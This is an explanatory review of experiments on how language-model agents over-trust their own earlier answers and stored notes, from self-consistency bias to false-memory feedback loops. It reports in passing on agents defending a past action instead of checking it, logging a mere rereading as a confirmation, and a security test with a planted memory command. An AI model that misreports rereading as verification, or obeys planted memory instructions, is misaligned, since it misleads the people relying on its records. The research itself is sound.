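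The prompt attributed the advice to another model and gave that model's accuracy as a figure from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was itself replaced by "xx". Gemma answered 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of these conditions. The researchers measured Gemma's confidence from the probability of the token "a" or "b", rescaled to match how often Gemma was right. For a one-token answer, this is close to sequence likelihood.

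Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and no advice opposed it, the model never changed its answer. Showing the model its first answer raised its confidence by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. This rise was unjustified because the answer came from the same question and the same weights, so it added no evidence.

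The table shows how far the model's final confidence in its first answer was above or below what Bayes' rule gives:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

The −0.30 reflects a separate error, which works in the opposite direction. Suppose the model is 75% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

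$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.3}{0.75 \times 0.3 + 0.25 \times 0.7} \approx 56\%.$$

When Gemma's first answer was hidden, disagreement lowered its confidence on average 2.6 times as much as it should have. When the answer was visible, disagreement lowered confidence twice as much as it should have, after Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the boost from seeing the answer. Agreement raised confidence only slightly more than it should have.

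A model that followed Bayes' rule would switch answers only if its confidence in its first answer was lower than the adviser's accuracy. An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss on these questions, but when Gemma was not shown its own first answer, it usually switched to such an adviser's answer unless its confidence was above 0.77. For an adviser with 60% accuracy, the threshold was 0.92.

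Other models made both errors to different degrees. Seeing the first answer raised confidence by about 0.2 in a larger Gemma model and 0.14 in GPT-4o. Without advice, GPT-4o changed its answer in 35% of trials when that answer was hidden and under 1% when it was visible. But when the advice disagreed, seeing the answer made little difference. GPT-4o changed it in 88% of trials when it was hidden and 84% when it was visible. OpenAI's o1-preview also changed its answer less often when it was visible, 18% of the time compared with 43%, though its confidence wasn't available. These are old models, and newer ones may behave differently.

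If the shop's agent resembles GPT-4o, it will plan confidently around the supplier's limit for months and then drop it as soon as any message contradicts it. That would help if the note is wrong and the message is right, but the agent would be just as likely to drop a correct note because of a mistaken message.

### Was it copying, or the name on the answer?

A model might keep a visible answer by copying it, since text already in the context window becomes more probable. Kumaran and colleagues tested for copying with a task that the model always got right, picking the even number out of two. When they replaced its first answer with the wrong one, the model changed it in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when the visible answer was its own correct one. The model therefore wasn't simply copying, but the visible answer could still have a weaker influence, which knowledge could overcome on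 an easy question but not on a hard one about latitude.

A better test left the first answer visible but attributed it to another model of similar size. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so the bias had disappeared. If copying alone had caused the bias, the bias should have remained, because Gemma could still copy the visible answer.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has a drive to be consistent with itself. The result fits that conclusion, but the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and the original prompt had no such warning about Gemma's own answer. To isolate the effect of authorship, the researchers would need to give the same warning in both prompts.

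They also suggest that the model treats its earlier answer as a substitute for the evidence behind it. This can be sensible for an agent. Gemma could still see the whole question, so its first answer added no information. But the shop's agent no longer has the supplier's email, and the note is its only record of what the email said. The agent should trust the note about as much as it would trust another careful reader's report of the email, without giving it extra weight for being its own.

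### How a proposed answer shifts the existing ones

A model may also accept its own note because it would have guessed the same thing without the note. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) studied how a proposed answer combines with what a model already rates as likely, using more than ten million trials on twelve open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

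One of their examples is the sum 4 × 28 + 15. The answer is 127, but a calculator tool reports 137. Let $q(y)$ be the probability the model gives to each answer $y$ before it sees the report. Afterwards, the probability is

$$p(y) \propto q(y)^{w}\, e^{\phi(y)}.$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The push $\phi$ is the effect of the report, which is positive for an answer that the model is inclined to accept from the report and zero for all others. The prior weight $w$ is how much the model's earlier leanings still count. At $w = 1$ they count in full, as Bayes' rule requires, and at $w = 0$ they don't count at all.

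Suppose the model already favoured 137 over 127 by 2 to 1, and thought 151 a thousand times less likely than 127. Let $w$ be 0.5, and let a report multiply the odds of whatever it proposes by 10. A report of 137 moves its odds against 127 to $\sqrt{2} \times 10$, or about 14 to 1, so the model almost certainly answers 137. A report of 151 moves its odds against 127 to $\sqrt{0.001} \times 10$, or about 1 to 3, so the model still finds 151 less likely than either 127 or 137. The two reports are equally strong, so the difference comes from how likely the model already found each mistake.

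The formula is approximate because some of the push reaches other answers, such as nearby numbers. In the nine models that Kawada and Kellis tested on arithmetic, $w$ was between 0.20 and 0.65, so these models gave their own leanings too little weight. This favors foreign errors most. At $w = 1$, the odds of 151 in the example would be only 1 to 100.

Kawada and Kellis had each model answer every problem 48 times without help and picked out its most common wrong answer as the error it was inclined to make. They then presented this answer as a tool's result or a user's suggestion, and did the same with other wrong numbers about as far from the correct answer. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own typical error in 65% of trials and the other errors in 6%. Two 70-billion-parameter Llama models accepted their own in 99% and the others in about 65%. Qwen3-4B accepted nearly everything, so it accepted its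 own errors only six percentage points more often than the others.

A model may give its typical wrong answer without any report, so persuasion doesn't explain all of this. In Llama-3.1-8B, that answer was already the most probable one on 48% of problems, and showing it to the model raised the figure to 98%.

Accepting a likely answer more readily than an unlikely one is reasonable in itself. But agreement means less when the source tends to make the same mistakes as the reader. Let $r$ be the probability that the source is right, and $\nu$ the share of its mistakes that take this particular form. By Bayes' rule, its report should multiply the odds of the proposed answer, against the true one, by

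$$\frac{r}{(1-r)\,\nu}.$$

For a source that is right 80% of the time, this factor is $4/\nu$. If half of its mistakes on the problem are 137, a report of 137 should multiply the odds by only 8. If one mistake in a thousand is 151, a report of 151 should multiply the odds by 4,000.

An agent rereading its own note has the same tendencies it had when it wrote the note, because its weights are the same. If it misread the email because it expected a limit to cover every product, the misreading will seem just as natural when it rereads the note on Tuesday. The agent's sense that the note is correct is then poor evidence of the note's accuracy.

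### How the source's description changes the weight

Kawada and Kellis also found that the same wrong number had more influence as a tool's result than as a user's statement. The tool's result pushed the model harder toward the number, and the model gave less weight to its earlier preference between that number and the right answer. For Gemma-4-E4B, this prior weight was 0.60 when a user proposed the number and 0.00 when a tool did, so in the tool's case the earlier preference no longer mattered.

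Wording also changed the effect. In all nine models, "I believe the answer is" was less persuasive than a user's statement that a calculator had shown the number, even though there was no calculator and both statements were just text in the prompt.

If an agent's software returns its notes file as a tool result, the agent could trust a guess it wrote on Monday as much as a measurement when it rereads it on Tuesday. It may trust a note less if the wording is "I think the limit is 100" and more if the wording is "the email states a limit of 100", even if it misread the email.

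### Rejecting an answer and using it anyway

Checking the note before using it seems an obvious safeguard. Kawada and Kellis tested this safeguard with logic puzzles in which the model must set variables to true or false so that a set of short conditions all hold. A proposed solution is easy to check but can be hard to find. Ministral-3B, the smallest model, solved only 2.6% of the puzzles without help.

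When asked for a solution and given a wrong one in the same prompt, the twelve models used the wrong one in 93% to 100% of trials. In separate prompts, Kawada and Kellis asked the models to judge the same wrong solutions and let them work through the conditions. Eleven models rejected at least 90% of the solutions. Qwen3-32B rejected all 2,287, but used every one when asked for a solution.

The model that used the solution had no record of having rejected it, because that verdict was in another context window. It may also not have checked the solution at all. When the models had to judge a solution in one word, ten of the twelve did no better than chance at telling valid solutions from invalid ones. On similar tasks from physics and biology, ten models typically wrote 33 tokens or fewer before answering, although they could have used 4,096. Gemma-4-31B often worked for longer, and it accepted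 wrong answers in 45% of its shortest attempts and 21% of its longest.

Failing to check is only part of the explanation. A model can also hold information that counts against an answer without using it. Kawada and Kellis looked inside two smaller models for a signal of whether a proposed number had the right last digit, a quick way to rule out many wrong sums. They could easily read the signal in both models. Strengthening or weakening it changed the answers of Gemma-4-E4B but had almost no effect on those of Llama-3.1-8B.

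When a model judges a claim after answering, its judgement may depend on the answer it gave. In a test on 60 problems, Llama-3.1-8B called the proposed number correct 29 times after answering. When Kawada and Kellis altered the model's internal activity so that it stopped using that number, it never called the number correct. An agent asked to review a note it has just acted on could therefore defend the action instead of checking the note.

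If the shop's agent doubts a line in its notes during Monday's review, that doubt can affect what it does on Tuesday only if it deletes the line or writes the doubt beside it. These puzzles didn't test whether the agent would act on a written doubt.

### Eight copies of one tool result

Kawada and Kellis also repeated a tool's wrong result one, two, four or eight times in a row and measured how far the repetition shifted the odds of the wrong number against the right one. If each copy acted like a new report, the shifts would add up. With a prior weight of 0.5, the formula predicts a total shift of $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots$, or almost twice that of a single copy.

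The actual changes were much smaller. Going from one copy to eight increased the shift in five of the nine models and reduced it in four. The shift in log-odds rose most in Gemma-4-E4B, from 22.6 to 28.6, and fell most in Llama-3.3-70B, from 28.0 to 24.1. Even the smallest shift from a single copy, 14.6 in Gemma-4-31B, multiplies the odds by about two million, so nearly all of the influence came from the first copy.

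A second message that wasn't an exact copy of the first, such as a user's sentence after a tool's result, still had an effect, so the models had not already shifted as far as they could. When the two messages were equally strong on their own, the second typically added about 30% to 60% as much as the first. Kawada and Kellis take the difference between exact copies and other second messages as a sign that models recognise some forms of dependence between reports.

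If so, they recognise the easiest form. A tool's result and a user's sentence can both come from the same email, and the second would still carry some weight, much like the news copies from different outlets. The models could also work out the answers to the arithmetic problems themselves, which they couldn't do for the supplier's limit.

### Three causes of trust in one's own note

An agent may trust its note more than it should because the note carries its name, because the note matches what the model already finds likely, or because the note appears several times. These causes usually occur together in a real notes file, since an agent writes under its own name, tends to write what it finds plausible, and repeats it in later entries. Each cause needs a different remedy, and three changes to the file would help tell them apart.

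One change is to attribute the supplier's limit to another agent and keep everything else the same. If the shop's agent then questions the limit more readily, the original attribution was part of the problem. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, changing the attribution removed the bias completely, but the answer there appeared in the conversation as the model's own reply. A notes file may come back as a document or a tool's result, so the agent may not treat it as its own to the same degree.

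To test whether the agent trusts the note partly because the model would have guessed the same figure, an experimenter could replace 100 with a figure the model is less likely to guess, such as 137. If the agent accepts 100 more readily, its trust doesn't come only from the note. Some preference for the likelier figure is justified, so the experimenter would first have to measure how likely the model finds each figure without the note. The experimenter could also give the same file to a model from a different company, which may not be inclined to guess the same figure.

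The third change is to delete every mention of the limit except one. Kawada and Kellis's results suggest that removing exact copies from one source would make little difference, though removing mentions that are worded differently or appear in different files might do more.

No experiment has yet varied all three causes at once: whose name is on a claim, how likely the claim is, and how often it appears. Kumaran and colleagues changed the name on an answer the model had already chosen, so their results can't show whether a model would defend an unlikely answer just because the answer carried the model's name. Kawada and Kellis varied how likely the answer was and how often it appeared, but always attributed it to a tool or a user. A full test would need eight versions of the note, one for each combination of the agent's name or another's, a likely or an unlikely figure, and one mention or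 several.

The match between an error in a note and the model's own tendency to make that error will probably be the hardest to remove. Software can change the name on a note or delete its copies, but that tendency comes from the model's weights.

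## One note read in every context window

An unchanged note can't become more convincing to an agent just because the agent has read it before. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights and $c_n$ the full text of the context window at the $n$th reading. The probability of any answer $y$ depends on these alone:

$$P_n(y) = f(y, c_n, \theta).$$

If the weights stay fixed and the fiftieth window contains the same text as the first, then $c_{50} = c_1$, so $P_{50}(y) = P_1(y)$ for every possible answer $y$. This is why Griffin and colleagues rejected the two-prompt design for GPT-3.

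Individual answers can still differ, because the software usually picks each token at random according to its probability. If the shop's agent has a 95% chance of capping the day's orders at 100 in each window, it will do so in about 95 of the first 100 windows and about 95 of the next 100.

In practice, the date, the task and the other notes in the file change from window to window. The agent may therefore be surer of the supplier's limit on Friday than on Monday, but it could just as easily be less sure. The number of earlier readings isn't the cause. An experimenter could check this by giving the agent the same task and an unchanged file in fifty new windows. If its confidence rose steadily, something else must have changed unnoticed, such as the model version or a summary that the software adds.

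A person who rereads a diary entry changes with each reading, because the entry gets easier to take in and the person may remember seeing it before. The agent could know it had read a note 49 times only if something in its context window recorded the count, and then the text in the window would no longer be the same. Such a count might well matter, since people find a statement somewhat truer when an experimenter merely describes it as repeated.

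Even if the agent's trust in the note stays constant, the risk of harm grows with the number of windows. Suppose that in 5% of windows the agent turns away a customer because of the mistaken limit. The chance that this happens at least once in $n$ windows is $1 - 0.95^n$, which is 5% for one window and 92% for fifty.

### Too much trust on the first reading

If rereading a note adds no trust, the first reading sets the level of trust, and that level can be too high. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how one remembered falsehood affects a model's answers. They took factual questions from TruthfulQA, a collection about common misconceptions, and preceded each with a user's memory that pointed to a wrong answer. One memory began "The familiar account I remember goes like this".

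With the false memory placed before the question, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and the share of its answers that endorsed the falsehood rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. Two other models showed smaller changes in the same direction.

In the main benchmark, the false belief came up in an earlier conversation of about ten turns, and a memory system had to store it and retrieve it later. In one case, the user remembered Albert Einstein as the source of "Insanity is doing the same thing over and over again and expecting different results", but there is no consensus on who said it first. The agent mentioned that the attribution might be wrong but still presented Einstein as the main candidate. It did this after storing the claim once, whereas a person might come to believe it after hearing it for years.

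DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of these factual questions correctly without any memory, and 56% to 63% with memory, depending on which of seven memory systems it used. The stored beliefs were the user's, so the model may have been deferring to the user. An agent doesn't have that reason to defer to its own note, so these figures may not apply to it.

Xiang and colleagues also asked "Are you sure?" after each answer. They conclude that the question strengthens the influence of memory, because DeepSeek's average accuracy over five kinds of task fell by 10 to 28 points in the four setups they highlight. Much of that drop came from tasks such as recommending a film, where the model should have used the memory. On the factual questions, its answers followed the false memory less often in every setup they tested. With the whole conversation in the window, the share of answers that followed it fell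 from 33% to 23%. For a factual note like the supplier's limit, the question may help a little.

### How 80% becomes 98.5%

Confidence can grow from one context window to the next if the agent saves its conclusions. Suppose the agent starts Monday with even odds that a supplier has a limit of 100 orders a day, and tests this by sending 110. Some arrive a day late. If such a delay is four times as likely when the limit is real as when it isn't, the odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. The agent writes, "Limit of 100 a day: 80% likely. Monday's batch of 110 came partly late."

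On Tuesday the agent reads this note, takes 80% as its starting point, and mistakenly counts Monday's delay as new evidence, although the 80% already includes it. That gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If the agent changes the figure in the file to 94% and makes the same mistake on Wednesday, it reaches 64 to 1, or 98.5%, even though it has still seen only one late delivery.

| Day | Correct figure | Counts the delay again, leaves the file alone | Counts the delay again, saves the new figure |
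|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Tuesday | 80% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Wednesday | 80% | 94.1% | 98.5% |
| Thursday | 80% | 94.1% | 99.6% |

The agent makes the same reasoning error in the last two columns. If it doesn't change the file, it starts each day from 80% and overshoots by 14 points. If it saves the new figure each day, the odds multiply by four daily and pass a million to 1 on the tenth day.

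The agent could prevent this by recording what a figure already includes, as in "80%, counting Monday's delay". This would be especially useful for memory systems that store probabilities. *Belief Memory* (2026) proposes such a system to keep alternatives that an ordinary note discards. In its example, an agent gets repeated timeouts from an online service and stores "API X failed", which leaves out the possibility that the problem was temporary. Storing a probability for each explanation keeps that possibility, but the agent can then inflate a probability by counting the same timeouts twice.

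### What can change between windows

The agent's confidence can build up over time only if something changes in the file or in the weights. This can happen in at least five ways, which researchers have measured to very different degrees.

| What happens between windows | Example | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting drops a doubt | "Probably 100 a day" becomes "100 a day" | The loss of the doubt, and its effect on decisions |
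| The agent records a rereading as a check | "Confirmed again on Tuesday" | Nothing directly |
| The agent copies the claim into more files | The limit appears in the notes, the summary and the plan | The effect of several copies in one window, but not in an agent's own files |
| The agent's actions leave records that look like evidence | A year of logs shows no day with more than 100 orders | One step, from a chance outcome to a lesson to a choice |
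| Someone trains the model on the agent's transcripts | The limit becomes part of the weights | Training on repeated false statements, but not on an agent's own transcripts |

Several of these can happen together. In the store that Chen and colleagues built, for instance, each wrong answer becomes a new record that the agent may read later.

### When rewriting drops a doubt

Many memory products rewrite conversations into short facts. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave two of them, mem0 and LangMem, five phrasings of a casual remark that someone called Alice had become an administrator. Both products turned every phrasing into a flat statement that Alice was an administrator. A store that kept the original wording did not do this with any of the five.

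Kwon then tested how a note's wording affected decisions. Five models had to grant or refuse access requests, with a note in the prompt about the status of Alice, who was really only a viewer. When the note stated flatly that she was an administrator, every model wrongly granted 81% of the requests. The figure is the same for all five because it reflects the mix of requests. When the note said she was "probably" an administrator, the two Claude models granted none and the other three granted 24% to 40%.

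So models can act on a written doubt, but not every kind. Four of the five treated "reportedly" exactly like a flat statement. An "unverified" label beside a flat statement made no difference to GPT-4o-mini or a Qwen model in one version of the task. Naming a source had little effect, and a false claim that the information came from the "system of record" didn't change the 81%. For the shop's agent, "the limit is probably 100" should therefore be safer than "the limit is 100 (unverified)".

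Leaving doubt out of a note can also make outdated information look current. Kwon gave the two products conversations in which Alice had been an administrator but had lost that status in a session the agent never saw. Nothing in the stored fact showed how old it was, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Each percentage is based on only 16 requests. When the conversation mentioned the change, both products updated the fact and the agent wrongly granted no requests.

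A second source was the best remedy. When three of the models could also consult a directory with Alice's true status, they granted no wrong requests and still granted the legitimate ones. The directory was always right in this experiment, but a real second source might not be.

When a rewrite drops the doubt from a note, the note's stated confidence rises in a single jump, because a flat statement has no more doubt to lose. The risk of this grows with each rewrite. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested which of two formats better protects a doubt by writing 60 claims in both. One format put the doubt in brackets after the claim, and the other put it on a separate labelled line, such as "CERTAINTY: unverified". A model then had to compress eight notes into either 25 or 12 words.

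When compressing text, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt in 30.3% of cases with a label and 14.4% with brackets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56.1% and 40.8%, respectively. Making the bracketed version longer didn't help.

Some of the losses were harmless, because the model dropped the whole claim. With the 25-word limit, Haiku kept about half of the claims in either form. Of those it kept, 80% still had their doubt when it was on a labelled line, compared with 43% when it was in brackets. If every rewriting carried the same independent risk, three rewritings would leave the doubt on 51% of surviving claims with labels and 8% with brackets. An agent that summarises its notes every week would rewrite them three times in less than a month.

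The limits in this test were very tight, so ordinary summaries may do less damage. A claim's origin also matters. Kwon had earlier found that 55% of memory entries based on conversational hearsay lost the signs of their uncertainty or origin, compared with 7% of entries based on business email.

### An error that survives contrary evidence

An agent can correct its notes when it rewrites them, but it might not. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that replace their whole memory after every action. A small Llama model writes each new summary from the previous summary, the last action and the agent's current observation. Choi and colleagues call it self-consistency bias when a wrong claim survives these updates.

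In their example, the old summary placed the agent in a bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The new observation showed that the agent was in a kitchen and the pot was empty. The model corrected the location, so it was using the observation, but it kept the claim about the pot.

The false claim about the pot stayed in the summary for several more updates, although the observations kept showing an empty pot. The claim then became vague and finally disappeared, but the summary never described the pot as empty. The agent's location was corrected and then became wrong again, even though the agent was still in the kitchen.

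Choi and colleagues picked out this single run afterwards, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often. They also trained versions of the agent with extra objectives. The version trained to make each summary less sensitive to changes in the previous one completed 94.8% of unfamiliar household tasks, compared with 92.5% for the ordinary version. But they didn't count errors in the summaries, and the agent uses the same weights to write summaries and choose actions, so better memory may not explain the improvement.

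The claim about the pot persisted, but nothing suggests that the agent became more confident in it. An unchanged notes file would have preserved the error just as well. It is more worrying that the agent had the evidence in front of it each time it copied the mistake, whereas the shop's agent no longer has the supplier's email.

### A lesson from bad luck

An agent's own actions can also change its notes. If the agent caps orders at 100 for a year, its logs will show no day above 100, whether or not the supplier has a limit. In a later window, the agent might treat those logs as evidence for the limit. No experiment has followed such a loop from beginning to end, but *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured an important part of a similar one, in which an agent draws a lesson from a chance outcome.

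Nakayashiki wrote 256 scenarios about recurring tasks such as making a backup. Each scenario had two tools and a log of how often each had worked. In one, the better tool had succeeded in 309 of 365 runs and the worse one in 196 of 365. In the previous run, an agent had chosen the better tool, which had failed because of a temporary error. This should hardly affect the next choice, because one more failure lowers the better tool's success rate from 84.7% to 84.4%, still far above the other tool's 53.7%.

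A model then wrote a lesson from that run, using the instructions of ReasoningBank, an existing memory method. In a new window, the same model chose a tool for the next run. It could see the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item. The memory item was the lesson from the failure in some windows and an irrelevant fact in others, so the evidence about the tools was the same in both.

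Averaged over eleven models, the worse tool was the choice in 11.6% of windows with the lesson and 0.4% with the irrelevant fact. A lesson written from a successful run of the better tool also gave 0.4%. The models differed greatly:

| Model | Irrelevant fact | Lesson from the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% |
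| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% |

The lessons help explain this. Claude Opus 5.5 called one failure "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised keeping the better tool. Qwen 3.8 Max sensibly advised trying the other tool in the same run if the first one fails. But in the next window it applied that advice to a run that hadn't started yet, and began with the worse tool.

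Some of these choices may be defensible. In half of the scenarios, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and there the lesson raised the share of worse choices by only about 4 points. In the other half, where a recent failure could signal continuing trouble, it raised the share by about 18 points. The lesson contained no observation that wasn't already available to the model, but the model's only information about its memory items was that they came from earlier runs, so it might have treated the lesson as drawing on wider experience.

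Repetition could also be part of the cause, because the lesson repeated a failure already reported in the window. When the window reported that the better tool had just succeeded, models given the same lesson chose the worse tool in only 0.2% of cases. Nakayashiki suggests replacing the lesson with a plain second report of the failure. If the models still switched tools, the second mention would be enough to explain the effect. If they didn't, the advice would be the likelier cause.

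Good luck had much less influence than bad luck. After the worse tool had happened to succeed, the models chose it again in 0.4% of windows with the lesson and 0.3% of windows with the irrelevant fact. One possible reason for the difference is that ReasoningBank's instruction for failed runs is to think about why the run failed and how to prevent it, which implies that the agent did something wrong.

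The effect of changing the instructions supports this explanation. When Nakayashiki asked the model to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand, the worse choices after a failure fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. They fell to 3.1% when all runs used the same instruction, which also let the model write that nothing needed to change. Neither version clearly helped Mistral Large 4. Both might also stop an agent from learning when a tool really has broken, but the experiment didn't test this.

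A security test might miss this problem. Nakayashiki also planted a memory item containing a command to use the worse tool, with no reason given. Kimi K3 never obeyed it and Grok 4.7 obeyed it in 4 of 1,024 cases, but both sometimes chose the worse tool after reading their own lessons.

### Rereading recorded as a check

The agent could also write "confirmed again" after only rereading its note. The new line adds no evidence, but in a later context window the agent can't tell it from a record of a phone call to the supplier. If the agent treats it as a real check, its confidence will grow, as in the late delivery example.

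The nearest evidence comes from studies that Nakayashiki cites. Asadolahi and colleagues found that agents that grade their own past work give inflated scores to wrong attempts and then reuse them. Dixit and colleagues found that an agent's written reflections can become repetitive and reinforce false beliefs. A direct test would give an agent the same note for fifty days, let it edit the file, and count how many of its "confirmations" followed an actual check.

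The number of times the agent reads an unchanged note could matter only if the agent is trained on its transcripts. A year of transcripts would contain the supplier's limit about 250 times, but nobody seems to have tested how training on an agent's own notes affects its confidence in them.

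## A store the agent fills with its own answers

An agent that saves its conclusions has more of its own writing to read each time. In Chen and colleagues' loop, the model answers from eight randomly drawn records at each step, and its answer is added to the store. The main version started with ten records, nine of which contained the wrong figure. After 150 steps, the model had written 150 of the 160 records.

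The researchers ran five open models with 8 to 27 billion weights, each from 44 starting stores that each had their own company, true figure and false figure. Of the 220 runs, 173 ended with more than half of the records false and 39 ended with less than a third false. Only 8 ended in between, compared with about 45 if the final shares had been evenly spread. The average final share of false records was 79%, but only 18 runs ended within ten percentage points of that average.

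### The copy function

The copy function is the probability that the model asserts a false value, given the share of the retrieved records that assert one. Chen and colleagues measured it by logging how many of the eight records were false at each step and what the model then answered. Three of the models gave a false answer this often:

| False records among the eight | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
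| Gemma 3 27B | 5% | 3% | 4% | 10% | 93% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 6% | 21% | 31% | 52% | 91% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 54% | 68% | 88% | 90% | 100% |

To see where this leads, let $f$ be the false share of a store with $n$ records, and let $g(f)$ be the probability that the next answer is false, averaged over the possible draws. The store holds $nf$ false records now. After one more answer it holds $nf + g(f)$ of them on average, out of $n+1$, so the expected change in the false share is

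$$\frac{nf+g(f)}{n+1} - f = \frac{g(f)-f}{n+1}.$$

The store gets worse when $g(f)$ is greater than $f$ and better when $g(f)$ is smaller. A model that ignored the records and gave a false answer 30% of the time would move the store towards 30% false from any starting point. Chen and colleagues simulated such a model, and 38% of its runs ended between 35% and 50% false, compared with 3% of the real runs.

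The real models' copy functions rise with the false share, so each answer added to the store makes later answers of the same kind more likely. In a large store that is half false, Gemma's copy function implies a 7% chance that the next answer is false, so the false share falls. In a store that is 99% false, the chance is 99.2%, so the false share rises slightly. The tipping point between falling and rising is just under 98%. For Qwen, the chance is higher than the false share everywhere from 50% to 99%, and all 44 of its runs ended with a mostly false store.

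The researchers also replaced each model with a rule that followed only its copy function. The share of simulated runs that ended mostly false was, on average, within five percentage points of the share of real runs that did. The error grew by about 15% when they measured the copy function on half of the 44 stores and predicted the other half. A copy function measured on three stores did much worse, predicting that 9% of Gemma's runs would end mostly false, when 68% did.

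### Two runs that parted at the first answer

Chen and colleagues picked out the Gemma runs that ended with the lowest and highest shares of false records. Both began with a draw of seven false records and one true one, and Gemma answered with the true figure in the first run and a false one in the second. About 20 answers later, the stores were 32% and 97% false, and at the end they were 7% and 99% false. Gemma gave the true figure 148 times out of 150 in the first run and never in the second.

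The copy function shows how much a single answer can matter in a small store. A draw of eight from the ten starting records includes the only true one 80% of the time. Gemma's answer is false 93% of the time when the draw includes that record and always false when it doesn't, so its first answer is false with a probability of $0.8 \times 0.93 + 0.2 \times 1$, or 94%. The chance that the second answer is false is 95% if the first was false, but 51% if the first was true, because the store then has two true records out of 11 and half of all draws include both.

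### Luck, or the figures themselves?

In that calculation, luck is the only difference between the two runs, but they also covered different companies and figures. Several published results suggest that these differences mattered a great deal.

In 28 of its 44 runs, Gemma never gave the true figure. The only true record would have come up about 23 times in each of those runs, less often as the store grew. If Gemma had a 7% chance of choosing that record each time, as the copy function implies, it would never have chosen the record in about 9 of the 44 runs (20%). Gemma seems to have had almost no chance of choosing the true figure in some stores and a good chance in others.

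Runs from stores that started with one false record out of ten support the same conclusion, since half of Gemma's 20 such runs ended mostly false. When one of the eight records drawn is false, Gemma's copy function gives a 3% chance of a false answer, far too low for the error to spread. But that 3% comes from runs that began with nine false records, and those runs reached draws with so few false records only if Gemma had already been choosing the true figure.

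Different models also tended to go wrong on the same stores. In one version of the experiment, the researchers started with nine stores and added 45 true records early on. With all five models, the same four stores ended up mostly false and the other five mostly true. In the main experiment, the starting store accounted for 58% of the variation in the final share of false records, and the model for only 6%.

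One explanation is that models favour one of two similar figures for reasons unrelated to which is true. Kawada and Kellis found such a preference when they gave models wrong sums. If the preference is unrelated to truth, it should favour the false figure in about half of the stores, which is how often a single false record took over in Gemma's runs. Chen and colleagues report that a model's successive answers within a run are more alike than independent draws would be, but they don't know why. A lasting preference for one figure would produce that similarity.

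For the shop's agent, this would make some mistakes far more dangerous than others. If 100 orders a day is the sort of limit the model would predict anyway, one record with that mistake could lead the agent to fill an otherwise correct store of notes with the same error.

### Why the false share stops at 159 out of 160

The program never deletes a record, so the one true record at the start is still there at the end. The worst possible run adds 150 false answers to the nine false records it began with:

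$$\frac{9+150}{10+150} = \frac{159}{160} \approx 99.4\%.$$

Gemma's second run ended exactly there. By then, a draw of eight had a 5% chance of including the true record.

The correct answer therefore stays in the store but becomes hard to find. Chen and colleagues built stores that were 90% false and asked four models the same question eight times, with a new draw each time. A single answer was right 13% to 23% of the time, but at least one of the eight was right for 63% to 75% of the questions. They conclude that when the score falls on such a store, the agent is answering less consistently but hasn't lost the information. This is useful to someone repairing the store, but it doesn't help the agent much, because an agent that gets seven wrong answers and one right one can't tell which is right.

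### Real capitals and larger models

A model has no prior knowledge of an invented company to check the records against, so Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the capitals of 36 real places, using another place's capital as the false answer. They first measured prior knowledge by asking each question ten times with an empty store. When all the retrieved records were false, models copied the false answer 71% of the time on the third of questions where their prior knowledge was weakest, and 41% of the time on the third where it was strongest. Prior knowledge partly protected the models, as it does people who read a falsehood twice.

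Far fewer stores ended up mostly false than with invented companies. The published shares imply that this happened in about 17% of runs when nine of the ten starting records were false, and in about 5% when one was. With invented companies and nine false starting records, the figures for the same two models were 71% and 82%.

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the whole difference. When every record gave the same false answer, the models always copied it for invented companies, but only 70% of the time for capitals they never got right without records. They may have recognised the false answer as the capital of another place. The shop's agent couldn't recognise a wrong daily limit that way, so its case is probably closer to that of the invented companies.

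The researchers also report a threshold. When the fraction $f$ of false records is small, a draw of eight contains one with a probability of about $8f$. If the model copies a single false record with probability $c$, the next answer is false with probability $8fc$, which is greater than $f$ when $c$ is above 1/8. This rule predicted the direction of change correctly in 353 of 360 runs on real capitals. However, the researchers measured $c$ on the same answers that made the store better or worse, so this result is weaker evidence for the rule than it appears.

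They predicted that larger models would resist, with fewer than half of the runs ending mostly false. All 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended mostly false, as did 14 of the 20 with GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and nobody has published the same test on current ones.

### When the search returns the same records every time

All of these results depend on drawing records at random. Chen and colleagues also tried a search that ranks records by how well they match the question, as most real systems do. When one record in ten was false at the start, this search lowered the share of runs that ended mostly false from 53% to 3%. When nine in ten were false, it raised the share from 93% to 100%.

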